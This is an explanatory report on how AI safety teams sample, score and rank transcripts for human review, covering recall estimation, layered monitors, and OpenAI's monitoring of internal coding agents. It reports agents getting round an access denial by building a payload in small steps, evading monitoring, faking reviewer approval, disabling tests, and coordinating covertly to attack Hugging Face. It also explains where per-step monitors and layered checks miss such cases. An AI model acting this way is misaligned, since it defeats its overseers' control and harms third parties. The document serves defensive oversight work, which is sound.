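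*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, points out that auditing only the discarded documents can also make recall look too high. It recommends sampling the documents reviewers have read as well, whether they marked them relevant or irrelevant. A safety team has the same reason to sample the transcripts it has read, because an audit of unread transcripts can't find a severe failure that a reviewer marked harmless.

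### Sampling more where there is some suspicion

In a plain random audit, reviewers mostly read transcripts that are almost certainly harmless. The team can find more failures by sampling more heavily from transcripts that have a fairly high priority score or that a second monitor flags as suspicious. Suppose the second monitor flags 2,000 of the 100,000 unread transcripts, including 80 of the 100 missed failures. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 reviews. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true 100.

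| | 1,000 from the whole pile | 500 suspicious, 500 others | 220 suspicious, 780 others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe failures found, on average | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Standard error of the estimated 100 | 99 | 64 | 56 |
| Upper bound on missed failures among the other 98,000 if their sample is clean | 300 | 588 | 377 |

The team has to weight each severe failure it finds by the inverse of that transcript's chance of selection. In the audit of 500 suspicious transcripts and 500 others, a suspicious transcript had a one in four chance of selection, so a severe failure there counts as 4. Any other transcript had a one in 196 chance, so a severe failure there counts as 196. If the team multiplied all 20 severe failures it found by 100, it would report 2,000 missed failures instead of 100.

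The split of 220 and 780 follows a standard rule for getting the most precise estimate, which is to sample each group in proportion to

number of items × √(expected rate of severe failures)

The team has to guess the rates. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the weights match the sampling.

Extra reviews of suspicious transcripts leave fewer for the rest. If reviewers read 500 of the other 98,000 transcripts and find no severe failures, as many as 588 could remain in that group, almost twice the figure for a plain audit. A team should concentrate on the suspicious transcripts if it wants more severe failures to study, but keep most of the audit for the others if it's more worried about what both monitors miss. Every unread transcript needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody samples.

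A second monitor can also give a rough estimate of recall. If reviewers confirm 20 severe failures among its flags, and the main queue had already caught 15 of them, the queue's recall is about 75%. This assumes the two monitors miss different failures. Both will tend to catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, especially if they run on similar models, so the estimate will usually be too high.

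### Estimating a rate with a classifier

People can't read 300,000 transcripts, but an AI judge can. A team could have a classifier label everything and then correct the count for the classifier's known errors:

estimated severe failures = items flagged × precision / recall

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) uses this correction to estimate how often attackers get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Its classifier scores each reply using the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that checks text for unsafe content. The method also needs fewer samples because it raises the threshold in steps. About a tenth of the samples pass each step, and the program generates new ones like those that passed. Multiplying the pass rates from all the steps gives the final rate. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take around 10 million ordinary samples, but only about 100,000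 with this approach. This reduction applies only to simulated conversations, because a team can't generate more real traffic.

Harmless traffic can easily ruin the estimate. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, so there are 999 ordinary conversations for each attacker's. If an ordinary conversation is just one thousandth as likely as an attacker's to score above the threshold, the ordinary ones add about as many flags as the attackers do, and the estimate doubles. In general,

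relative error = ((1 − η) / η) × (share of ordinary conversations flagged / share of attackers' conversations flagged)

where η is the share of users who are attackers. The rate of successful attacks is lower than η, because only 5% to 25% of the attacks in the study worked. With one attacker in 1,000 users, that is between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 20,000 conversations.

Collecting more samples doesn't fix the error caused by a poorly chosen score. With one such score, the estimates stayed at about 70% of the correct value whether there were 20,000 samples or 500,000. The correction also has to be calculated from the same kind of traffic as the failures being estimated. With the best score, estimates were off by 2.6% on average when the correction came from the same style of attack. When the same correction was applied to a second style, the estimate was about 42% too low. Recalculating the correction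 from labelled examples of the second style cut the error to 2.9%.

These errors are small partly because the test was easy. Wang and colleagues calculated their reference rates by multiplying the measured success rate of the attacks by an assumed share of attackers, and those rates were uncertain by about 28%. The results show that the correction works when a team has good labels from the same traffic, but not that it could estimate an unknown rate in a live service.

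Severe failures are much harder to count this way. The company in the first section had 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 of them severe, and a monitor that flagged nine of the ten along with 5% of the rest. If the number of severe failures doubled to 20, the number of flags would rise only from about 50,009 to 50,017. The formula would still give an estimate of 10 if the company used the old precision and recall. To notice the change, the company would have to measure precision again by reading thousands of flagged transcripts for each severe failure it found.

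### Planted and recorded cases

The formula also requires the classifier's recall, which the team doesn't know. The team can estimate it by writing, say, 40 transcripts with severe failures, adding them to the real traffic, and counting how many rank in the first k places. Software can check their positions, so this takes no reviewer time, although showing reviewers a few of them also tests whether people recognise the failures. Since the team knows the label of every planted transcript, it can use the usual intervals for recall and plant more transcripts if the intervals are too wide.

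Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Suppose the team plants 40 cases of agents deleting files and the queue catches all of them. The team still doesn't know whether the queue would catch an assistant that gradually talks someone out of taking their medicine, and planting another 200 deletions would only narrow the confidence interval for recall on deletions. Planted failures may also be more obvious than real ones, because their writers want no doubt about the label.

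Recorded cases are past failures, so they are more realistic, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. A team can't measure recall with failures that its own queue found, because the result will always be 100%. Cases from user complaints, outside researchers and random audits are better, though complaints still don't cover harm that users don't recognise, such as distortion of their own beliefs.

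### Lessons from drug safety

Pharmacovigilance specialists, who watch for side effects of medicines, also search large collections of reports for rare cases. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn that a test set with an unrealistic share of positive cases or too few difficult ones can make a system look better than it is. They also recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. They base their advice on three systems, one that finds reports about pregnancy, one that finds duplicate reports, and one that removes people's names.

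The name remover shows how much the share of correct flags depends on how common names are in the test set. Few reports contained names, so Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, used software to look for likely names to train it on. Of the 467 reports they labelled, 299 contained a name. For the test set, they drew 5,042 reports at random, of which only 71 contained names. The system caught 155 of the 179 name words in the test set, or 87%, and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other words, but only 55% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on a test set as rich in names as the training reports, about 96% would have been correct.

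The software also found too few of the hard cases. It started from common first and last names and had trouble finding initials, so the researchers added rules for them. Words of three letters or fewer still made up only 25% of the name words in the training reports, compared with 40% in the random test set. The system caught 94% of the longer names and 75% of the short ones. If the test set had contained the same share of short names as the training reports, the system's recall would have been 90% instead of 87%. This small difference would be much larger for a kind of failure that a monitor almost never catches.

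A random test set was practical here because about 1.4% of the reports contained names. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 5,042 would usually contain no positives. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) used a common compromise in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*. They measured precision on a random selection of the pairs their method flagged, and recall on sets of duplicates that people had already labelled. The recall figure is less certain because it depends on how people found those duplicates.

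Recall can also vary between parts of the same collection. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* gives an expected recall of 75% for all pregnancy reports in its database but 91% for those in one electronic format, so recall for the other reports must be below 75%. A safety team that mixes chats with agent logs could easily have a similar gap, and planted cases of only one type wouldn't reveal it.

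An expert on Meldau's team read all 13 reports in which the system had missed at least part of a name. In one, the missed name could identify someone directly, and in two more it could do so in combination with other details. The other ten were unlikely to identify anyone. The system had therefore missed names in 18% of the reports that contained them, but put someone's privacy at risk in about 4%. In three of the 13, it was doubtful that the missed text, such as "Person A", was a name at all.

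Reading the cases can also change a decision about the system. Hand-written rules caught one of the surnames that the main system had missed, and missing a surname can do more damage than missing a pair of initials. That may justify adding the rules, even though they raised recall only from 87% to 88% and cut precision from 55% to 26%.

A safety team should read each missed severe failure closely and work out why its score was low. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's records near the end of a long log, and the monitor had read only the first 50 pages. The monitor will also have missed the ends of other logs of that length, so the team can search those now instead of waiting for another audit to find the next case by luck.

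## Turning scores into an order of review

A monitor may estimate how likely a transcript is to contain a failure, how bad the failure would be and how many people it could affect. A team needs a rule to combine these estimates into one ranking, and common rules can rank the same two transcripts in opposite orders.

### Combining severity and likelihood

The rule with the clearest meaning multiplies the chance of each severity tier by its harm weight and adds up the results:

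expected harm = Σ (chance of tier × harm weight of tier)

With the tenfold weights, a transcript with a 1% chance of an extreme failure, a 5% chance of a serious one and a 20% chance of a moderate one scores 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 units. If the probabilities are accurate, reviewing the highest scores first catches the most harm on average for any number of reviews. But small errors in low probabilities can change the score a lot. Raising the chance of an extreme failure from 1% to 3% adds 20 units, as much as two certain moderate failures, and a monitor may not be able to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

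Some systems use a weighted sum of ratings instead. *CART*, the automated attack system, uses this formula by default:

score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × reach + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

The first three ratings run from 1 to 5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A failure that scores at least 4.2 gets the label P0, the most urgent. The cutoff is 3.2 for P1 and 2.0 for P2, and anything lower is P3.

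Suppose the judge is certain that an assistant keeps asking a pointless question, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent deleted a company's database. Both problems have the same reach.

| | Severity | Reach | Reproducibility | 5 × confidence | Score | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Pointless question | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.35 | P1 |
| Possible database deletion | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.15 | P2 |

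The trivial question ranks above the possible deletion because going from the lowest severity to the highest adds only 1.4 points, while the question gains 1.6 points from being certain and easy to reproduce. The question has an expected harm of 1 unit and the possible deletion has 200, so ranking by expected harm would put the deletion first even if the question turned up 100 times as often.

The problem also affects confirmed failures. A failure of severity 3 with top ratings for everything else scores 4.3 and gets a P0, while a failure of severity 5 that is certain but rates 3 for both reach and reproducibility scores 4.1 and gets a P1. *CART* also gives a score of zero to anything its judge decides is not a failure, so a real database deletion might never enter the queue if the judge thought it unlikely. *CART* presents its weights as one possible policy, and a team could give severity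 more weight. But a sum of ratings from 1 to 5 can't easily represent one failure being 1,000 times as bad as another.

Multiplying ratings isn't much better. Hospitals and engineers often multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses this method to assess checks on radiation treatment, but acknowledges that it can misorder risks when severity is high and frequency is low. If we leave out detection, an extreme but very rare failure might score 5 × 1 = 5, below a mild and occasional one at 2 × 3 = 6. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that tables combining frequency and severity ratings can do worse than random choice when the more severe harms are the rarer ones, as is usual with AI failures.

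OWASP's AIVSS scoring system uses a different formula for security flaws in AI agents. It starts with a standard severity score out of 10 and adds part of the difference between that score and 10, adding more for agents with more autonomy, memory and access to tools. Good safeguards can reduce the total by up to a third. A flaw that scores 2.1 in ordinary software can reach 7.1 in a powerful agent. OWASP warns against averaging these scores and advises treating scores within the same band as equal. This avoids false precision, but it ranks a 7.0 above a 6.9 and level with an 8.9. A team that can review only part of a band also needs another way to choose within it.

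### Strict order by tier

A team can avoid trade-offs between tiers by putting every suspected extreme failure first, then every suspected serious one, and so on. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDRE*, imitate this order with very steep weights. Their system tests the defences of AI agents by rewriting the add-ons that agents load, and it prefers versions in which a security scanner finds fewer serious problems. Each high-severity finding counts 10,000, each medium one 1,000 and each low one 10. (An equation in the main text has 100 for a low one, which gives the same order in their data.)

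In 804 scans, no add-on had more than nine medium findings or five low ones. Together, those would score 9,050, less than a single high-severity finding. Zhu and colleagues compared the weights with less steep ones on 1,703 pairs of add-ons. Equal weights put 107 pairs in the wrong order and tied another 303, while weights of 3, 2 and 1 put 13 in the wrong order and tied 66. The steep weights made no errors, but an add-on with 11 medium findings would outscore one with a single high-severity finding. A team that wants strict order can instead sort by the number of high-severity findings, then medium, then low, without using weights.

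Zhu and colleagues describe their order as a design choice, not a measure of relative harm. Using that order is riskier in a review queue, where failures are only suspected. Suppose a monitor gives each of 60 transcripts a 0.1% chance of an extreme failure, so each is worth 1 unit. Following the order strictly would fill all 50 places in the queue with these transcripts and leave out one with a 90% chance of a serious failure, which is worth 90 units.

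Strict order and expected harm rank the tiers the same way if every suspicion has at least a 10% chance of being right. An extreme failure has a weight of 1,000, so a 10% chance of one has an expected harm of 100, the same as a serious failure that is certain. A sensible compromise is therefore to put suspected extreme failures first only when their probability is above some minimum, and to rank everything else by expected harm.

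### What a review can still change

Expected harm measures what is at stake, but a reviewer can often prevent only part of it. A more useful quantity is

value of a review = chance of failure × harm × share of harm the review would prevent − cost of the review

A transcript with a 1% chance of an extreme failure has an expected harm of 10 units. If a review would prevent half of that harm, the review is worth 5 units before costs. Reviewing a transcript with a 90% chance of a moderate failure that the reviewer could fully correct is worth 9 units, so that transcript should come first.

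*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. A review is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. This assumes that r is the same for every item. If r were 1%, no item with less than a 1% chance of error would be worth reviewing, however severe the error. The assumption may suit documents in which reviewers introduce errors of their own. In a safety queue, it is more natural to assume that reviewers miss a certain share of the failures they read. An item with a very small chance of disaster can then still be worth reviewing.

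Park and colleagues tested what happens when a queue takes account of how easy errors are to correct. They score each answer as

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

Their test had 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 20% of the total. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with that limit. Only some of the errors had a definite correction in the evidence. The risk ranking led reviewers to about 43 of these correctable errors and the review-value ranking to about 102, so the share of wrong answers still uncorrected after review was 88.1% with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

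But severe errors were harder to correct, so the share of severity-weighted error left unread rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. In one run, the review-value queue left unread only 7% of wrong numbers, which had the lowest impact rating, but 63% of wrong conclusions, which had the highest. It also left unread every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied.

The choice of scales explains much of this. Park and colleagues set repairability between 0.09 and 1, an 11-fold range, but impact only between 1 and 3. With the tenfold harm weights, an extreme failure with a repairability of 0.09 would still count 90 times as much as a fully repairable minor one. In a smaller test, an AI model estimated the risk for 200 answers. Ranking by risk alone left 69% of the severity-weighted error unread, compared with 77% for risk times repairability and 64% when impact was included too. Realistic harm weights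 are therefore especially important when multiplying by repairability.

A safety team should define repairability broadly. Park and colleagues gave credit only for correcting an answer, not for blocking it or passing it to someone else. A reviewer who finds that an agent has deleted a database can still switch the agent off before it deletes another. If the team counted only damage that could be repaired, the worst failures would move towards the back of the queue because they were irreversible.

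These estimates are also easy to get wrong. Park and colleagues set theirs by hand, one for each type of error. When they raised the inputs to those estimates by 0.2, the advantage in uncorrected errors disappeared (88.8%, against 88.1% for risk alone). A team with little evidence about repairability would do better to leave it out of the ranking.

### Harm that grows while a case waits

Social media companies have a similar problem with harmful posts, because each view adds to the harm until somebody removes the post. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes queues ranked by a review value that depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Predicted views are uncertain, though, and *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be better to wait and see whether a post spreads.

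In their example, a text post and a video arrive in each period, and reviewers have time for one. An unread text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, for a total of 10. An unread video does 3 units in its first period, and then has an even chance of doing no more harm or doing 6 units in each of the next four. Its expected harm is 15, so ranking by expected harm always puts the video first and leaves the text post unread, which results in 10 units of harm per period. If reviewers wait one period and then read only the videos that spread, each video does 3 units of harm in its first period, but reviewers have time for half the text posts. The average harm falls to 3 + 5 = 8 units per period.

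For real queues, Gocmen and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance of a violation by predicted future views, with a cap on the views. The cap stops posts that are unlikely to break the rules from rising to the top just because they might go viral. In simulations with real YouTube view counts and invented violation probabilities, the cap saved 11% to 20% of reviewers' hours for the same reduction in harmful views.

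A safety team could treat a mild fault that is slowly spreading among users the same way, since the team can move it up the queue if it spreads faster. The method doesn't suit sudden harm, because the money may be gone by the time an agent's access to a payment system has clearly become a problem.

### When cases take different amounts of time

When transcripts vary in length, ranking them by harm prevented per hour of review can leave time unused. Suppose a team has 10 hours and two cases. Reviewing the first would take 6 hours and prevent 60 units of harm, while reviewing the second would take all 10 hours and prevent 90. The first ranks higher, at 10 units an hour compared with 9, but reviewing it leaves only 4 hours, which isn't enough for the second. The team therefore prevents 60 units of harm instead of 90.

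Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who must choose which items to pack within a weight limit. The best choice depends on the whole set of cases. If there were also a 4-hour case worth 32 units, the team should read both it and the 6-hour case, for a total of 92 units, even though the new case has the worst rate of the three.

Ranking by rate and stopping at the first case that doesn't fit never loses more than the value of that case. The loss is small when every case takes minutes, but it can be large when one case could take most of the week. A simple precaution is to compare the total value from the rate ranking with the value of the best single case that fits, and choose the larger. For a few hundred cases with lengths measured in whole minutes, a computer can also find the set with the highest total value.

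The rate ranking is right if the team will eventually read everything. Suppose each case does harm in proportion to its value for every hour until its review ends. Reading the 6-hour case first gives a total harm of 60 × 6 + 90 × 16 = 1,800, while starting with the 10-hour case gives 90 × 10 + 60 × 16 = 1,860. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates queues for content moderation, lists this "bang-per-buck" rule among the simple options. It also describes a priority formula with a term that grows as a job waits, to help meet review deadlines. Without such a term, a steady supply of short cases could keep a long agent log waiting forever.

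### Why the front of the queue looks worse than it is

Scores contain errors, and sorting by score brings the items with the largest upward errors to the front. Even if 1,000 transcripts were equally risky, the 50 with the highest scores would look riskier than average by about two standard deviations of the scoring error.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three options have the same true value, the one that looks best will seem better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options the figure is about 2, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse is weaker when one option really is better than the rest. For true values one standard deviation apart, *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the original paper's average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54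 standard deviations.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much noise inflates the top score. If half the variation in scores is noise, the top item's true lead over the average is about half its measured lead. A team that added up the expected harm in its top 50 transcripts would therefore predict much more harm than its reviewers will find.

This doesn't necessarily mean the order is wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If every score is equally noisy, correcting the scores leaves the order unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, the order becomes less reliable, because the noisiest scores tend to land at the top and bottom of the list. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a study of schools in Pennsylvania,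 where six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so luck affects it more.

The usual correction is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink uncertain scores more. *SAGE* (2026), which searches for better prompts for language models, uses the standard formula:

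adjusted score = average + b × (score − average), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of true values and s is the typical error in that item's score. Suppose the average score is 10 and τ is 10. A monitor that scores chats fairly accurately gives one a score of 40, with a typical error of 5. It gives a log from a new kind of agent a score of 60, with a typical error of 20. For the chat, b is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 34. For the log, b is 0.2 and the adjusted score is 20, so the chat moves ahead of the log.

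That is an improvement if the monitor often raises false alarms about unfamiliar logs. But such a log would then need a raw score above 130 to rank above the chat, so a new kind of disaster could stay near the back of the queue because it is unfamiliar. The formula makes this worse by assuming that true values follow a normal curve. When harm is heavily skewed, a very high score is more likely to reflect real harm than the formula implies.

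Shrinking a score gives the best guess about that transcript, but it doesn't account for what reading an unfamiliar transcript would teach a team about future ones. A team can order most of its queue by the shrunken scores and reserve some places for unfamiliar transcripts. It can also send transcripts with high but uncertain scores for a second check, perhaps by a different AI judge.

### Grouping similar cases

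If 30 transcripts near the front show the same minor fault, reviewers will learn little from reading more than a few. Reading only one frees 29 places for other failures. In the invented set, skipping the other 29 gives up 29 units of harm, or 1.9% of the total, if capture counts only the transcripts people read, but it gives up nothing if the review leads to a fix for all 30 users.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software that groups the steps in agents' logs by how similar their text is. It can process millions of steps because it doesn't need a language model to read each one. Dar warns that the groups can miss nuances and that old categories may fit badly once agents' behavior changes.

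An agent that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a customer's records may produce almost identical logs, despite the large difference in harm. Groups can also grow in small steps, as when deleting a temporary folder is grouped with deleting a user's folder, and then both are grouped with deleting a customer's records. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which groups agent failures by cause, guards against this by checking how similar the whole group is as well as each pair.

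A team should rank a group by its worst suspected member and read that member first, rather than the most typical one. It's also worth reading the member least like the others, since it is the most likely to be in the wrong group.

For coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading 20 recent failed runs, expanding to about 100 varied ones, and sorting them into five to ten classes. How often each class occurs helps decide what to measure first, but the final priority depends on how serious its consequences are and how much work it takes to fix.

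### Reserved places

If a ranking places one kind of failure too low, reviewers never see the examples that would reveal the mistake, so it goes uncorrected. A team can prevent this by reserving some places in the review queue for each type of failure, or for transcripts chosen at random.

Ranking D shows how much the choice matters. It has three severe failures in the first three places and one at position 900. Suppose the failure at position 900 is the extreme one, and it occurs in one of 50 agent logs, all ranked below the top 50. The team reads the first 45 transcripts as usual and can fill the remaining five review places in several ways.

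| Use of the last five places | Chance of reading the extreme failure | Average share of harm caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next five in the ranking | 0% | 20% |
| Five unread transcripts at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Five agent logs at random | 10% | 27% |
| Top five agent logs, if the extreme failure is among them | 100% | 85% |

Five random places almost never catch a particular severe failure. They are mainly useful for estimating what the queue misses. Reserving places for agent logs works much better here, but only because the team chose the right type. It works best if the scores rank the logs well relative to each other, even though they rank all logs too low compared with chats.

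A reserved place displaces the transcript the team would otherwise have read. In a perfect ranking of the invented set, the 50th transcript is a minor failure, so if the review in the reserved place finds no failure, the team misses 1 unit of harm, or less than 0.1% of the total. With time for only 20 reviews, the last place would go to a moderate failure, and the team would miss 10 units. With time for four, it would miss 100 units, or 6.5%. A minimum for each type displaces nothing if enough transcripts of that type already score high enough to be reviewed.

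Teams with few reviewers can rotate the reserved places among types instead of covering every type each week. The method *CART* uses to decide what to test could help them choose the types. After testing each risk category once, it usually draws a random but plausible failure rate for each category and tests the one with the highest draw. A category with 10 failures in 100 tests will usually draw a rate near 11%. One with a single test and no failures could draw almost any rate, and its draw would be the higher of the two about 80% of the time. But the method counts every failure equally, so the reserved places would increasingly go to frequent, trivial faults. To prevent this, a safety team should multiply each draw by the harm that type of failure could do.

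## How safety teams set and run their queues

A rule for ordering a queue needs a monitor to supply the scores, people who respond in time, and a way to notice when either stops working. OpenAI has described parts of its system several times since March 2026, which lets us compare a queue in actual use with the measures and methods above.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's systems and could try to change the safeguards around them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the company monitored these agents as of March 2026. A monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending. The monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, assigned the session a category and a severity level, and sent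 suspicious cases to people.

In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were provoking the agents to test the system (red-teaming). That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read them all, so their order hardly matters. The threshold for the moderate tier matters much more, because people may never see the sessions below it.

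None of the 20 million real sessions reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. If the monitor catches every such case, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 in 20 million. If it catches a tenth of them, the limit is about 30 in 20 million. OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how many failures the monitor misses in real traffic, so the true rate can't be reliably estimated from this result.

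The evidence on how much the monitor misses came from easier tests. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that this test was easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

One case it caught shows why a monitor should read whole sessions. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several ways around the restriction and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. A monitor that scored each step separately might have ranked them all low. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

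Severity labels from different organisations can be hard to compare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. OpenAI's moderate alerts came from fewer than one session in 10,000, so Transluce's "severe" was more than 200 times as common as OpenAI's "moderate". The agents and their work differed, and OpenAI's monitor may have missed some cases, but much of the gap probably comes from how each organisation defined severity. Transluce's severe cases include agents that falsely claimed a reviewer's approval or quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. If a team took its harm weights from one scale and its counts from the other, the total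 would be meaningless.

Sessions outside a monitoring system never enter the queue, however severe their failures are.

### Several monitors in a row

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company had by October: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming.

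Teams usually arrange checks this way to limit costs, since a cheap check can cover every session and leave the expensive ones for the few that look suspicious. To see how this affects a queue, suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them with severe failures, and each of four layers passes on 90% of the severe failures it receives and 10% of the harmless sessions.

| Passed on by | Severe failures | Harmless sessions |
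|---|---:|---:|
| Before any check | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Probes | 9 | 100,000 |
| Model reviewer | 8.1 | 10,000 |
| Investigative agent | 7.3 | 1,000 |
| Automated investigation | 6.6 | 100 |

People would read about 107 cases, of which six or seven would be real. The single monitor in the first section caught nine of the ten but also raised 50,000 false alarms. The layers therefore miss two or three more severe failures than the single monitor but eliminate nearly all the reading. Real layers won't remove false alarms quite this well, because a harmless session that one monitor wrongly flags will often be flagged by the next. They may also miss fewer failures, since those obvious enough for the probes to flag are probably easier for the later layers to catch.

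An audit of such a system should sample what each layer discards. In the example, the automated investigation discards about 900 harmless sessions and 0.7 severe failures, so reading 90 of its discards gives a 7% chance of finding a severe failure. The probes discard 900,000 harmless sessions and one severe failure, so reading 90 of their discards gives a chance of one in 10,000. A team that samples discards will therefore learn quickly if the investigation is missing too many severe failures, but it needs planted cases to learn much about the probes.

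Privacy makes random audits harder because they require people to read sessions that nothing has flagged. In the March system, people saw only the interactions that looked problematic, which OpenAI presented as a way to limit how much human reviewers read. A random audit gives up some of that protection. A team could reduce the intrusion by first removing names and other personal details, provided enough context remains to judge severity.

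### Which cases to investigate and disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for deciding which cases to investigate and make public. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers new ways for models to act without authorisation or to coordinate with other models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). OpenAI was also rolling out a way to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). A case that a colleague reports can reach the review queue even if every monitor gave it a low score.

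These criteria give weight to novelty, which expected harm leaves out. The fortieth case of an agent deleting a user's files may do more damage than the first case of two agents exchanging hidden messages, but the safety team learns about something it wasn't looking for from the hidden messages. Shrinking uncertain scores would push that unfamiliar case further down the queue, which is another reason to reserve a few places.

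Novelty is a poor guide to how often misalignment happens, though. Six reports in six months don't mean that it happens once a month, and a seventh could reflect a better monitor, a worse model or a lower bar for disclosure.

OpenAI also uses AI models to look for subtle signs of trouble in how users react during conversations, on the theory that people respond when a model fails to help them, sometimes without realising why. Even if severe failures were twice as common in the flagged conversations as in the rest of the traffic, 50 flagged transcripts from the invented set would contain only about 0.4 severe failures on average, compared with 0.2 in a random 50. A signal of that strength would be weak on its own, and for some harms it could make reviewers less likely to see the failures, because Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to approve of conversations that may be distorting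 their beliefs.

### What other companies publish

Meta ranks posts for human review by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. These are the components of expected harm, but Meta's public explanation doesn't include their weights, so outsiders can't tell how many mild violations the company would count as equal to a severe one.

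Large platforms publish a measure of what remains after moderation. YouTube and Meta both sample views and estimate what share went to content that breaks the rules. The sampling doesn't depend on the review queue, so the estimate includes posts that the queue missed. But the estimate can't separate the effect of good ranking from that of automatic removal, and it counts all rule-breaking views equally, however severe the content. A platform could halve the rate by removing more spam while still missing every credible threat of violence.

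Anthropic has described a tool called Clio, which groups similar conversations and shows analysts a summary of each group. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups that come from too few users. This suits research on how people use a model, but it would also hide a disaster that happened to one user, so a team also needs monitors that score conversations one at a time. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for safety research proposes monitors that escalate suspicious actions for closer review, but none of these accounts gives a figure for capture.

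### Triage after the Hugging Face incident

Sometimes a team must build a queue after a severe failure has happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, as well as about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

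OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, so that set could have included at most about 285 of the 700 attackers. A later search for the address of the agents' message board found 1,196 transcripts. By the time they had the wider set, the investigators also understood events better. They had thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the work.

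A queue that ranks transcripts one by one can easily miss an incident like this, because many of the agents' messages would look minor on their own. Once a reviewer finds one severe failure, searching every log for traces of it, such as a shared address or an unusual file name, may be more useful than continuing through the queue.

To check how much they were missing, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't show much more than that, because even if they had traced all 100, the exact 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 96%, which leaves room for more than 2,000 untraced messages out of some 63,000. The check also counts all messages equally, though a few missing ones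 could have mattered a great deal.

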